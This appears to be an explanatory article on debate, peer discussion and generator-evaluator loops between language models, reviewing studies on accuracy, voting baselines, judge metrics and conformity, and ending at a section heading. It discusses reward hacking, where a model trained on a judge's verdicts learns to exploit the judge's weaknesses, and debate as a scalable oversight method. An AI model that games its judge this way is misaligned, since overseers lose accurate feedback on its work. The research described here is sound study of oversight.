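# Debate and generator-evaluator loops between language models: how they work and how reliable they are

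## What debate and generator-evaluator loops are, and how they are measured

In debate and generator-evaluator loops, language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, work on one another's answers. Copies of a model may discuss a question, two models may argue in front of a judge, or one model may write while another checks the work and sends it back. Developers use these arrangements to get better answers from existing models. Safety researchers are also interested in them because a person or a weak model might be able to supervise a stronger model with the help of a second strong model that looks for the first one's mistakes.

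Papers use "debate" for two different setups. Most papers on "multi-agent debate" describe a discussion among equals with no judge, which is more clearly called peer discussion. In judged debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, two sides argue and a judge decides between them.

### One question, three arrangements

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates peer discussion with an arithmetic problem about counting the gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems.

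In peer discussion, two or more instances of a model first answer separately. In the treasure-chest example, one instance reaches 225 through muddled algebra and the other reaches 595. A program then pastes each instance's answer into the other's prompt and asks for an updated response. The instance that began with 225 now gets the rubies right, but it also mistakenly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. After one more exchange, both give 595. The discussion has no outside judge and may not end in agreement, so the designer needs a rule for stopping. According to Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, most systems choose the final answer by majority vote, by consensus or by adding a judge, and almost all stop after a fixed number of rounds.

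In a judged debate on the same sum, the generator, often called Alice in debate papers, answers 560 and shows its working. The critic, often called Bob, reads the question and the working, then writes an objection saying that Alice subtracted the 35 twice, once when counting the rubies and again when counting the emeralds. The judge reads all of this and rules on whether 560 is right. The judge can settle the objection by rereading one clause of the question, without doing the whole sum. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which both debaters also write out reasoning before their arguments, which neither the opponent nor the judge sees. A longer version gives Alice a rebuttal before the verdict.

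Protocols differ in whether they assign sides to the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, mostly assign the two debaters opposite answers, so one has to defend a wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, have the generator defend its own answer and leave the critic free to agree with it.

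Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a recipe for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, implements a simple generator-evaluator loop in a few dozen lines of code. One call to a model writes an answer. A second call receives the task and the answer, without the generator's reasoning, and returns a grade with written feedback. If the answer doesn't pass, the program calls the generator again with the task, its previous attempts and the latest feedback. If the answer were 560, the evaluator would reply that there should be twice 140 emeralds; if it were 595, the evaluator would pass it. The generator and evaluator don't compete as debaters do. The evaluator both criticises and decides, and its comments go to the generator, whereas a critic in a debate writes for the judge.

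The recipe's loop runs until the evaluator accepts the output. It is sensible to limit attempts or spending, since some evaluators never will. The evaluator can be a model, a test suite or a proof checker. If it is a model, someone has to specify what counts as acceptable. Anthropic's March 2026 post on building long-running applications describes an evaluator that clicks through the finished program as a user would, scores it on several criteria, and fails the work if any score falls below a threshold.

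### Three uses for the same exchange

A user may want a better answer, so they run the discussion or the loop and keep only the final text. An overseer may want an existing answer labeled right or wrong, or accepted or rejected. A developer may want to turn such labels into a reward for training.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that received high rewards more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model judge assigns the rewards, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when an automatic check against the known answer does. Debate fits this scheme by rewarding both sides. Kenton and colleagues (2026) had the judge vote on each debate eight times. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's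 is 1 − r. If the generator wins six of the eight votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

Training carries a risk of reward hacking, which the other uses mostly avoid. In reward hacking, a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better. Suppose a judge tends to accept any long solution that ends confidently. This weakness may do little harm with the answers a model ordinarily writes. But if training rewards long, confident solutions, the model writes more of them, and the judge's verdicts become less informative about which answers are right.

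For this reason a good result in one use does not carry over to another. When a group of copies reaches better answers, that doesn't give anyone a way to tell which of its answers are wrong. If both instances had settled on 560, the user would have seen only that they agreed. Accuracy in labeling a fixed set of answers shows how a judge performs when no model is being trained on its verdicts. Elasky and colleagues state that better labels do not guarantee that models trained on them will improve or stay robust. They add that a rebuttal that changes no verdict could still be useful in training, because it gives the model more varied material to learn from. The theorems behind debate guarantee accurate supervision only for debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues therefore described their 2024 tests, which involved no training, as a proxy.

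*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between judging and learning mathematically. In its model, the debaters face a stream of questions and learn only how the judge ruled on each debate, never the true answer. A mistake is a question on which the generator proposes the wrong answer. For every constant d greater than 1, the paper constructs problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge never errs, but on which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labels, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a term that grows roughly with the square root of k, so the learner's error rate settles towards that of the labels. In learning from debate, the learner's error rate may never settle towards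 the judge's. These are worst cases, and practical training may go much better, but they show that a judge that is nearly always right does not guarantee a trained model that is nearly always right.

### Scalable oversight, and whether checking is easier

Scalable oversight is the search for training methods that use the abilities of AI systems to help people give accurate feedback to systems more capable than themselves. Lechner and colleagues state the problem in terms of a function f that assigns the right action to each situation and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. The overseer must train a model to compute f and check that a trained model does so. Lechner and colleagues point out that most of the theory has dealt with checking and neglected training.

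All three arrangements rest on the premise that checking an answer, or comparing two, is easier than producing one. In peer discussion, models must recognise the better solution when they read it. A debate judge must be able to follow an objection it would not have found, and an evaluator must catch faults in work it perhaps could not have written.

For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one. When two 1,000-digit primes are multiplied together, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*). To prove that a logical formula can be true, it is enough to give values for its variables that make it true. A failing test likewise shows that a computer program is wrong, whoever wrote it. But these checks tend to work in only one direction. No comparably short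 proof is known, in general, that *no* values will make a formula true, and a hundred passing tests do not show that a program is correct.

A reliable checker can, in principle, also be used to produce answers, by testing candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that the gap between checking and producing is the computation needed for search. Whether search can in general be avoided is the P versus NP question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes recalling a fact from recognising it, which is a different kind of gap. For example, a person may pick a name off a list that they could not have recalled unprompted.

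The premise that checking is easier than producing weakens as the number of acceptable answers grows. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that producing can then be easier, because a producer needs only one acceptable answer while a checker has to judge every borderline case. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of naming a Dutch soccer player, where confirming an answer can take work even with a list of the famous ones.

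A research plan is a much harder case of the same kind. Many different plans would be acceptable, and a fluent model can write something that looks like one of them in a minute. A plan's flaw may be an unstated causal assumption or a confounding factor that only a specialist, or the experiment itself, would expose. The checker can judge such plans only approximately. Choosing the ones it rates highest may raise the average quality, but doesn't guarantee that any single plan is sound.

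"Hard to check" also covers very different situations. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a 2026 forum post, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard ones to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. The hard tasks include plans that could be tested, but only with a year and a large budget, and essays that can't be tested because readers will never agree on their merit. For matters of taste, Anthropic has the evaluator judge whether a web page follows a set of written design principles instead of whether it is beautiful. That gives the evaluator something definite to grade, but the principles may not capture what people like.

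Even in mathematics, the way a judge's task is framed can remove the advantage of judging an answer over solving the problem. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules on the final answer and not on the reasoning, so a critic who finds a bad step has not shown that the answer is wrong. The judge may then have to work out the right answer independently, which is close to solving the problem.

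### What the arrangements have to beat

A judge's accuracy after a debate is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the judge's accuracy when answering alone. If the judge does no better after a debate, the stronger models have not improved its accuracy. In some experiments, the debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge. Researchers can then also measure the judge's accuracy when it has the text. A closer comparison shows the judge the proposed answer without any arguments, which separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of seeing an answer.

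In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer before the judge, with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position. But researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and few users face an assistant instructed to mislead them that often. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose, is the fairer test of what an opponent adds.

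Peer discussion is compared with a different baseline, the majority vote, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common. Both methods should get the same amount of computation. Three instances that answer once and revise twice write nine answers in total, so the vote should get at least nine samples. If it got only three, gains from extra computation would be attributed to the discussion. Similarly, a generator that gets five drafts should be compared with five independent attempts, plus as many more as the evaluator's computation would allow.

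In training experiments, RLAIF without a critic measures how well the judge does unaided, and RLVR, which trains on the known answers, provides an approximate upper bound. This upper bound is available only for tasks with known answers, which is why so much of the research uses mathematics and code. Kenton and colleagues keep the answers out of debate training and use them only to measure whether the model has started to fool the judge. Researchers therefore have the most difficulty checking whether such oversight works on tasks without known answers, which are the tasks that need it most.

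### Scoring a judge

A judge can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm in training, because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold a reward from good work. Accuracy counts both errors equally, and a judge can score well on it without evaluating the answers.

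Take 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and a judge that accepts every one. Its accuracy is 70%, although it has let through all 30 wrong answers. Macro-F1 exposes this by scoring the two classes of answer separately. scikit-learn's *f1_score*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives the formula for each class:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For each class, TP is the number of answers the judge correctly assigned to it, FP is the number it wrongly assigned to it, and FN is the number of answers in the class that it missed. F1 is 140 / (140 + 30), or 0.82, for right answers and 0 for wrong answers, because the judge identified none of the wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the two scores, about 0.41.

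The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures how closely verdicts and truth go together:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In this formula, TP counts right answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. The score runs from −1 for a judge that is always wrong to +1 for one that is always right, and a judge that tosses a coin scores 0 on average. For the judge that accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace each count that is zero with a tiny number and show that the score tends to 0 as that number shrinks, so 0 is the conventional value.

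Compare a judge that makes just as many errors but does discriminate, accepting 49 of the 70 right answers and only 9 of the 30 wrong ones:

| | Accepts everything | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.37 |

The macro-F1 of a judge that accepts every answer rises with the share of right answers, from 0.33 when half are right to 0.47 when nine in ten are. Its MCC stays at 0 whatever the share. This makes MCC useful in training, where the share of right answers shifts as the model learns, so Kenton and colleagues use a fall in the judge's MCC during training as their working definition of reward hacking.

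## Model copies that discuss a question and revise their answers

Du and colleagues ran peer discussion mostly with three copies of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, over two rounds. The copies first answer separately, and their solutions often differ because a model picks its words partly at random. Each copy then reads the others' solutions and revises its own. All the copies revise at once, using the solutions from the previous round. After the last round, the program takes the most common answer.

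In these early runs, the copies nearly always converged on one answer, so the final vote was rarely needed. When the request to revise encouraged the copies to rely more on their own solutions, they took longer to agree, and the answer they agreed on was more often right.

Later designs change which copies read each other's solutions. In a sparse discussion, each copy reads solutions from only a few others, which reduces the amount of text it has to process. In a centralised discussion, a single agent reads all the solutions and writes the update. Tillmann describes a system in which a copy drops out once it has given the same answer twice. For larger groups, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT condense the other copies' solutions into one summary, which also improved the results.

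Other designs give the copies different roles or combine different models. Du and colleagues told the copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. They also paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 school maths problems, and together the two solved 17, compared with 14 for ChatGPT alone and 11 for Bard alone. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which the final vote gives more weight to confident agents, or to agents that kept the same answer from round to round.

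The gains reported in 2023 looked large, but they came from comparing discussions that produced at least six answers with votes that counted only three. On 100 arithmetic problems, one copy of GPT-3.5 got 67% right, a vote among three copies got 69%, and a discussion got 82%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, though with 100 problems a gap of four points could be due to chance. In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not do.

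### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose five copies answer independently and each is right with probability 0.6. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

If five copies of a model each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, even though no copy has read another's work. With nine copies, accuracy reaches 73%. If each copy has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong copies all give the same wrong answer, voting lowers accuracy, to 32% with five copies.

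Wrong answers often differ from one another, though, especially in arithmetic, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that as long as the right answer is the single most likely one, the vote's chance of finding it approaches certainty as the number of independent copies grows. Their general bound is loose. With four options, the right one at 40% and the others at 20% each, it guarantees nothing until there are more than 100 copies, so they derive a sharper result for small groups. In practice a few copies can be enough. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 81% of their arithmetic problems, and a vote among five copies solved 99%.

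All of this depends on the copies making different mistakes. A model that is right 60% of the time may be one that always gets the same 60% of questions right, and then a vote changes nothing. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, measure the problem with the correlation ρ between the copies' errors. In their model, n correlated answers are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

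independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, nine answers are worth 2.6 independent answers, and no number of copies is worth more than 3.3. This matters for discussion as well, since copies that read one another's solutions tend to become more alike.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues measured what the exchange itself contributes by comparing discussion among five copies of a model with a vote on five opening answers, without discussion, across seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, single copies averaged 72%, the best form of discussion 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote scored higher even though it used far less computation. Its lead came mostly from the two maths benchmarks, and on medical and commonsense questions some of the Qwen discussions scored two or three points higher than the vote.

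They explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief is a tally of points. Say an agent starts with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the tallies, then draws an answer from those probabilities.) In each round the agent reads the latest answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer's tally each time that answer appears. If all five copies start with the same tally, three of the five answers will be right on average, so the expected new tally is 6 to 4 and the probability is still 0.6.

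Any single discussion can go either way. Four right answers would raise the agent's probability to 7/10, and two would lower it to 5/10, but these movements cancel out on average. In symbols, if p is the agent's belief in the right answer and t counts the rounds, then

E[pₜ | tallies after round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁.

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In Pólya's urn, a classic example, you repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls drifts, but its expected value never changes.

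The theorem applies only to each copy's chance of being right, so the vote can still become less accurate. In the theorem's model, all the copies add the same answers to their tallies. This makes their beliefs more alike, so the final vote combines fewer independent opinions than the opening vote did.

The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that an agent's peers are on average exactly as likely to be right as the agent is. This fails for a weak model among strong ones, which can expect to improve, although Choi and colleagues show that a suitably defined group belief remains a martingale even then. The second is that each answer, right or wrong, adds one point, whatever reasoning comes with it. This rules out the possibility that a model can recognise a better solution when it reads one, which is how discussion is supposed to help. So the theorem shows that discussion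 won't help copies that only count how many peers gave each answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models do more than that.

Choi and colleagues found that the copies' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts. They also tried to break the symmetry. In one version, a copy that had once given the right answer kept it for good, and average accuracy with Qwen rose to about 83%. That figure is only an upper limit, because the method requires knowing the right answer. Two usable versions relied on the majority instead. In one, copies kept any answer that matched the last vote, and in the other, they switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both reached about 76%, which was better than ordinary discussion but slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

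Some of the evidence doesn't fit a neutral process. On arithmetic, the Qwen group's voted accuracy was 76% after two rounds and 67% after three, well below the 81% of a single copy, so something was actively lowering it. *When Debate Helps* (2026) also reports discussions that depart from the martingale, and finds that the gain depends on how often at least one model proposes the right answer at the start. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale alongside a more favourable 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues, who treat discussion as inference about hidden concepts behind the answers and prove conditions under which it beats the opening vote. The two results don't contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions.

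### Tests with equal budgets

Researchers who compare voting and discussion at equal computation measure that computation in different ways. They may match the number of answers, the amount of text the models write, or all the text the models process, including what they read. Discussion looks worst when the measure includes reading, because every copy reads its peers' solutions in every round.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared discussion with voting, using nine answers for each. In the discussion, three agents answered over three rounds. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. They tested 23 open models, the largest with 109 billion parameters, on four automatically scored tasks and a biography-writing task.

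| Task | One answer | Discussion (3 agents × 3 rounds) | Vote among 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Mean | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Discussion and the vote both beat a single answer by four points on average. Only the vote's lead on commonsense questions was statistically significant. The two methods produced about the same amount of text, but discussion required processing 3.4 times as much text in total and took 1.6 times as long. Almost all of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In a separate run with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds.

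Ferreira and colleagues also found that some models returned empty final answers when a long discussion filled their context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle. The scoring program marked these answers wrong. In one comparison, discussion initially scored 1.84 points below voting, but only 0.06 points below after they reran the affected cases with a larger window. Older reports that discussion does worse than voting may therefore be partly due to full context windows.

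Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by making reading and writing share one fixed window, so each solution an agent read left it less room to work. For example, suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the question takes 200, and each solution takes 300. In a group of three, each agent has 1,200 tokens left for reasoning after reading the others' solutions. In a group of six, each has 300, which may be too few to reach an answer. Across five open models, four tasks and 980 combinations of window and group size, the vote matched or beat discussion in 93% of cases, and discussion was significantly ahead in 0.5%. The gap nearly vanished when the window was large, so the result applies mainly where space is scarce. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent reasoning improves compute efficiency*, found discussion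 ahead of the vote when each agent had its own window.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether revision helps because copies read their peers' solutions. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. When revising, each copy saw its peers' solutions in one condition, only its own previous answer in another (a form of self-correction), and solutions to unrelated problems in a third. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more awkward numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU subjects.

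| | One answer | Peers' solutions | Own answer only | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Hard** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| **MMLU-Hard** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

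Models that revised their answers alone did better than models that read peers' solutions in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama were not significant. Both methods ran for the same number of rounds, but the discussions did worse despite using 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, even reading solutions to unrelated problems helped more than reading solutions to the problem it was solving.

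Ministral's 20.7% on GSM-Hard is the least reliable of these results, because the copies could write only 350 tokens per turn on that benchmark. On MMLU-Hard, the same limit had cut off so many of Ministral's responses that 82.2% contained no usable answer, so Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 tokens there. They attribute much of Ministral's apparent decline to cut-off responses, because the model wrote more after reading its peers' answers. The gaps of three to six points for Qwen and Ministral on MMLU-Hard are better evidence that discussion itself hurt performance.

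*PACE* (2026) lists further comparisons with similar results. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a discussion group the same number of thinking tokens, and the single agent matched or beat the group on reasoning benchmarks. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 260 configurations of models with tools, a broader class of systems than discussion groups. They found that extra agents helped less as the underlying model improved, and lowered performance once the model alone scored above about 45%.

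Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Ferreira and colleagues chose them because the strongest models already answer nearly all of these benchmark questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement through discussion. These tests therefore don't show whether the strongest models gain from discussing problems that are hard for them.

### Conformity and repair

Discussion improves accuracy only if more copies switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that, with Qwen on MMLU-Hard, copies that had the right answer abandoned it 12.9% of the time after reading their peers' responses, while copies that had a wrong answer corrected it 18.9% of the time. Because about 60% of the copies were right to begin with, these rates mean that out of 100 copies, roughly eight would go from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. The net effect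 on accuracy is close to zero, as in the martingale model.

The balance between right answers lost and wrong answers corrected varies from case to case. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's copies dropped 6.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones, a clear net gain, although the vote was more accurate when each copy revised alone. On MMLU-Hard, Llama's copies dropped 21.4% of their right answers and corrected 15.8% of their wrong ones. Ministral's copies dropped 70% of their right answers on GSM-Hard, but the length limit probably inflates that figure. In a much larger set of runs, Ferreira and colleagues counted helpful changes in 7.6% of cases and harmful ones in 4.0%. Their discussions corrected errors but did not beat a vote among independent answers, because six extra independent answers corrected about as many.

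The harmful changes seem to come largely from copies following the majority. In the last round on MMLU-Hard, Qwen's copies adopted the most common answer of the previous round 85.5% of the time. On GSM-Hard, the rate was nearly as high when each copy saw two peers (69.4%) as when it saw nine (73.4%). A small trial with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 95.4%, so a larger model may be no more independent. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this conformity to training that rewards models for agreeing with users. However, their measure also counts the many cases in which the majority was right and following it corrected a mistake.

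The number of right answers the group had but failed to choose is a better sign of the damage. After discussion on MMLU-Hard, at least one of the ten Qwen copies had the right answer on 74.3% of questions, but the group's vote was right on only 60.7%. No voting rule could recover all of that difference, since picking out a lone right answer requires knowing which one it is. Discussion also made the groups look more certain than they should. On average, 90.1% of the copies agreed on the final answer after discussion, compared with 81.7% when they revised alone, even though they were right more often alone. A user who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the less accurate method more.

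In 2023, Du and colleagues noticed that copies of a model were easy to persuade on facts the model was unsure about, and hard to persuade on facts that every copy stated alike. They suggested that ease of persuasion could measure the model's confidence. This works only when that confidence is well founded, because the copies will also be hard to persuade out of an error they all share.

### Different models, selected questions and training

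One remedy for copies sharing errors and deferring to one another is to mix models from different developers. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of initial wrong majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. But when they compared 80 mixed teams of three with votes among nine independent answers from the same three models, the teams scored 1.04 points lower. A vote therefore captures the benefit of mixing models without any discussion. Teams of five, drawn from four models, roughly tied with votes among fifteen answers, and one type of team beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU.

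Giving copies of one model different personas didn't produce the same diversity. In the same study it lowered accuracy, typically by two to four points where the effect was clear. Accuracy fell most in teams with nearly identical personas, so the personas themselves seem to cause the drop, rather than the variety among them. The drop was smaller for more capable models, and with Llama 4 Scout, the largest in the pool, persona teams beat the vote on two tasks. This may partly explain why Du and colleagues saw a gain with GPT-3.5.

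Another approach is to control what the copies read. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter model that passes on, unaltered, only the solutions that disagree most with one another and with the last vote. Each copy also sees the result of that vote and a score for how certain the model was of each answer. Averaged over six benchmarks, this method beat ordinary discussion and voting on all four small models tested. Its lead over voting ranged from about one to six points and was largest for the weakest model. However, the filter adds a model call in every round, and a vote using the same computation would have counted more answers.

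Discussion could also be limited to the questions that need it. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) has different models answer first, then discuss only if they disagree. With K models and T rounds, a question takes K calls if they agree and K + K × T if they don't. Three models that discuss a quarter of the questions for two rounds would average 4.5 calls per question, compared with nine if they discussed every question.

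Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested whether disagreement among a model's answers identifies the questions that benefit from discussion. They took 300 questions that require combining several facts, drew three answers to each from a small model, and started a discussion only if all three differed. In the discussion, two agents criticised each other's answers and a moderator gave the final one. This rule beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. Always choosing correctly between voting and discussion would have gained 12.3 and 9.0 points.

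The breakdown for Llama shows why the rule recovers so little:

| Three opening answers | Questions | Discussion repaired the vote | Discussion spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, discussion seldom did harm, since there were few right votes to overturn. But the last row counts only two harmful cases, so the safety of discussing such questions needs a larger test. The rule also misses many repairs, because 31 of the 47 came on questions where at least two answers agreed, and it never sends those to discussion. (The paper's abstract says the vote was unanimous in 66% of repairs, but in its table that figure covers unanimous and two-to-one votes together.) Asking the model to challenge its own unanimous answers didn't help identify the wrong ones, since it changed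 its answer in all 127 cases, possibly because the prompt was badly worded.

The remaining reply is that ordinary models have never learned to use their peers' reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train them to do so in *Learning from Self-Debate*, using Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. The model writes eight solutions to each maths problem, and the program rewards those with the right final answer. The program then shows the model, in random order, one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both and writes new solutions, which are rewarded in the same way. Since the more common answer is sometimes wrong, the model can't always earn the reward by following the majority. Like other training with automatic checks, the method needs problems with known answers.

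Liu and colleagues justify this by adding a term to the tally model. Besides counting its peers' answers, an agent adds points of its own after examining their reasoning. The earlier agent, with 3 points to 2, expects three right answers among the five it reads. If it adds 2 further points and splits them in line with its existing belief, 1.2 go to the right answer and its probability stays at 0.6. If its examination leads it to give the right answer 1.6 of those points, the expected probability rises to (3 + 3 + 1.6) / 12, or about 0.63. With better judgment, the probability is therefore no longer a martingale. The gains shrink with each round, because the tallies grow and new points count for less, while the copies' answers become more alike. This fits the early improvement and later decline in most of their experiments.

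In tests of the new training, five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base answered problems from four maths benchmarks and then discussed them for one round. After ordinary training on known answers, the discussion slightly lowered average accuracy, from 54.2% for the opening vote to 53.6%. After the new training, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%. So models can learn to make better use of their peers' solutions, and the same training made them better at working alone.

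That training also improved voting. Across the four benchmarks, the newly trained model averaged 65.0% by voting over independent answers and 61.6% through discussion. On three of the benchmarks, voting used 32 answers per problem, while discussion used only ten. On the fourth, MATH500, voting used only four answers and scored 88.4%, compared with 88.2% for discussion.

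## Loops in which one model writes and another checks

Unlike peer discussion, a generator-evaluator loop separates writing from checking. It starts with a task, a set of criteria and a budget, and runs as follows:

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The evaluator compares the draft with the criteria and returns a verdict with feedback.
3. If the draft passes, or the budget has run out, the loop stops and returns a draft.
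4. Otherwise the generator reads the task, its earlier drafts and the feedback, and writes a new draft, which goes back to step 2.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave an early version in which one model does everything. If x is the task, yₜ the current draft, fₜ the feedback on it and M the model, then

fₜ = M(x, yₜ) and yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ),

with different instructions for each kind of call. Asked for a program that sums the numbers from 1 to N, the model first wrote one that adds them one at a time. Its feedback pointed to the slow loop and proposed the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the second draft used. The loop ran for at most four rounds.

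The gains depended heavily on the task. With GPT-4, graders preferred the revised chat reply to the original in 74.6% of comparisons, and the share of programs that the model managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Accuracy on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of its maths solutions, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so it identified nothing to revise.

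Some of the other gains came from better instructions. On a task that involves writing a sentence containing up to 30 given words, Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) moved the helpful detail from the feedback instructions into the first prompt. A single draft then scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

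*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory to the loop. After a failed attempt, a separate model call writes a short account of what went wrong, and the next attempt starts over with up to three of these accounts in its prompt. In one text game, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp and failed because it looked for the mug first. The account of that failure included the lamp's location and advice to find the lamp first, and the second attempt succeeded.

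For programming, the Reflexion model also wrote and ran up to six tests. Shinn and colleagues evaluated the loop on 50 hard Rust programming problems, removing each part in turn. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. Without written reflections, the loop solved 60%. Without tests, it solved 52%, because the model kept editing programs that were already correct. The 68% and 52% results each differ from GPT-4 alone by only four problems, so the differences are suggestive at best.

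By the end of 2024, Anthropic was presenting the loop to developers as a standard pattern called the evaluator-optimizer. It recommends the pattern when the criteria are clear, feedback demonstrably improves the output, and a model can supply that feedback.

### How often an accepted answer is right

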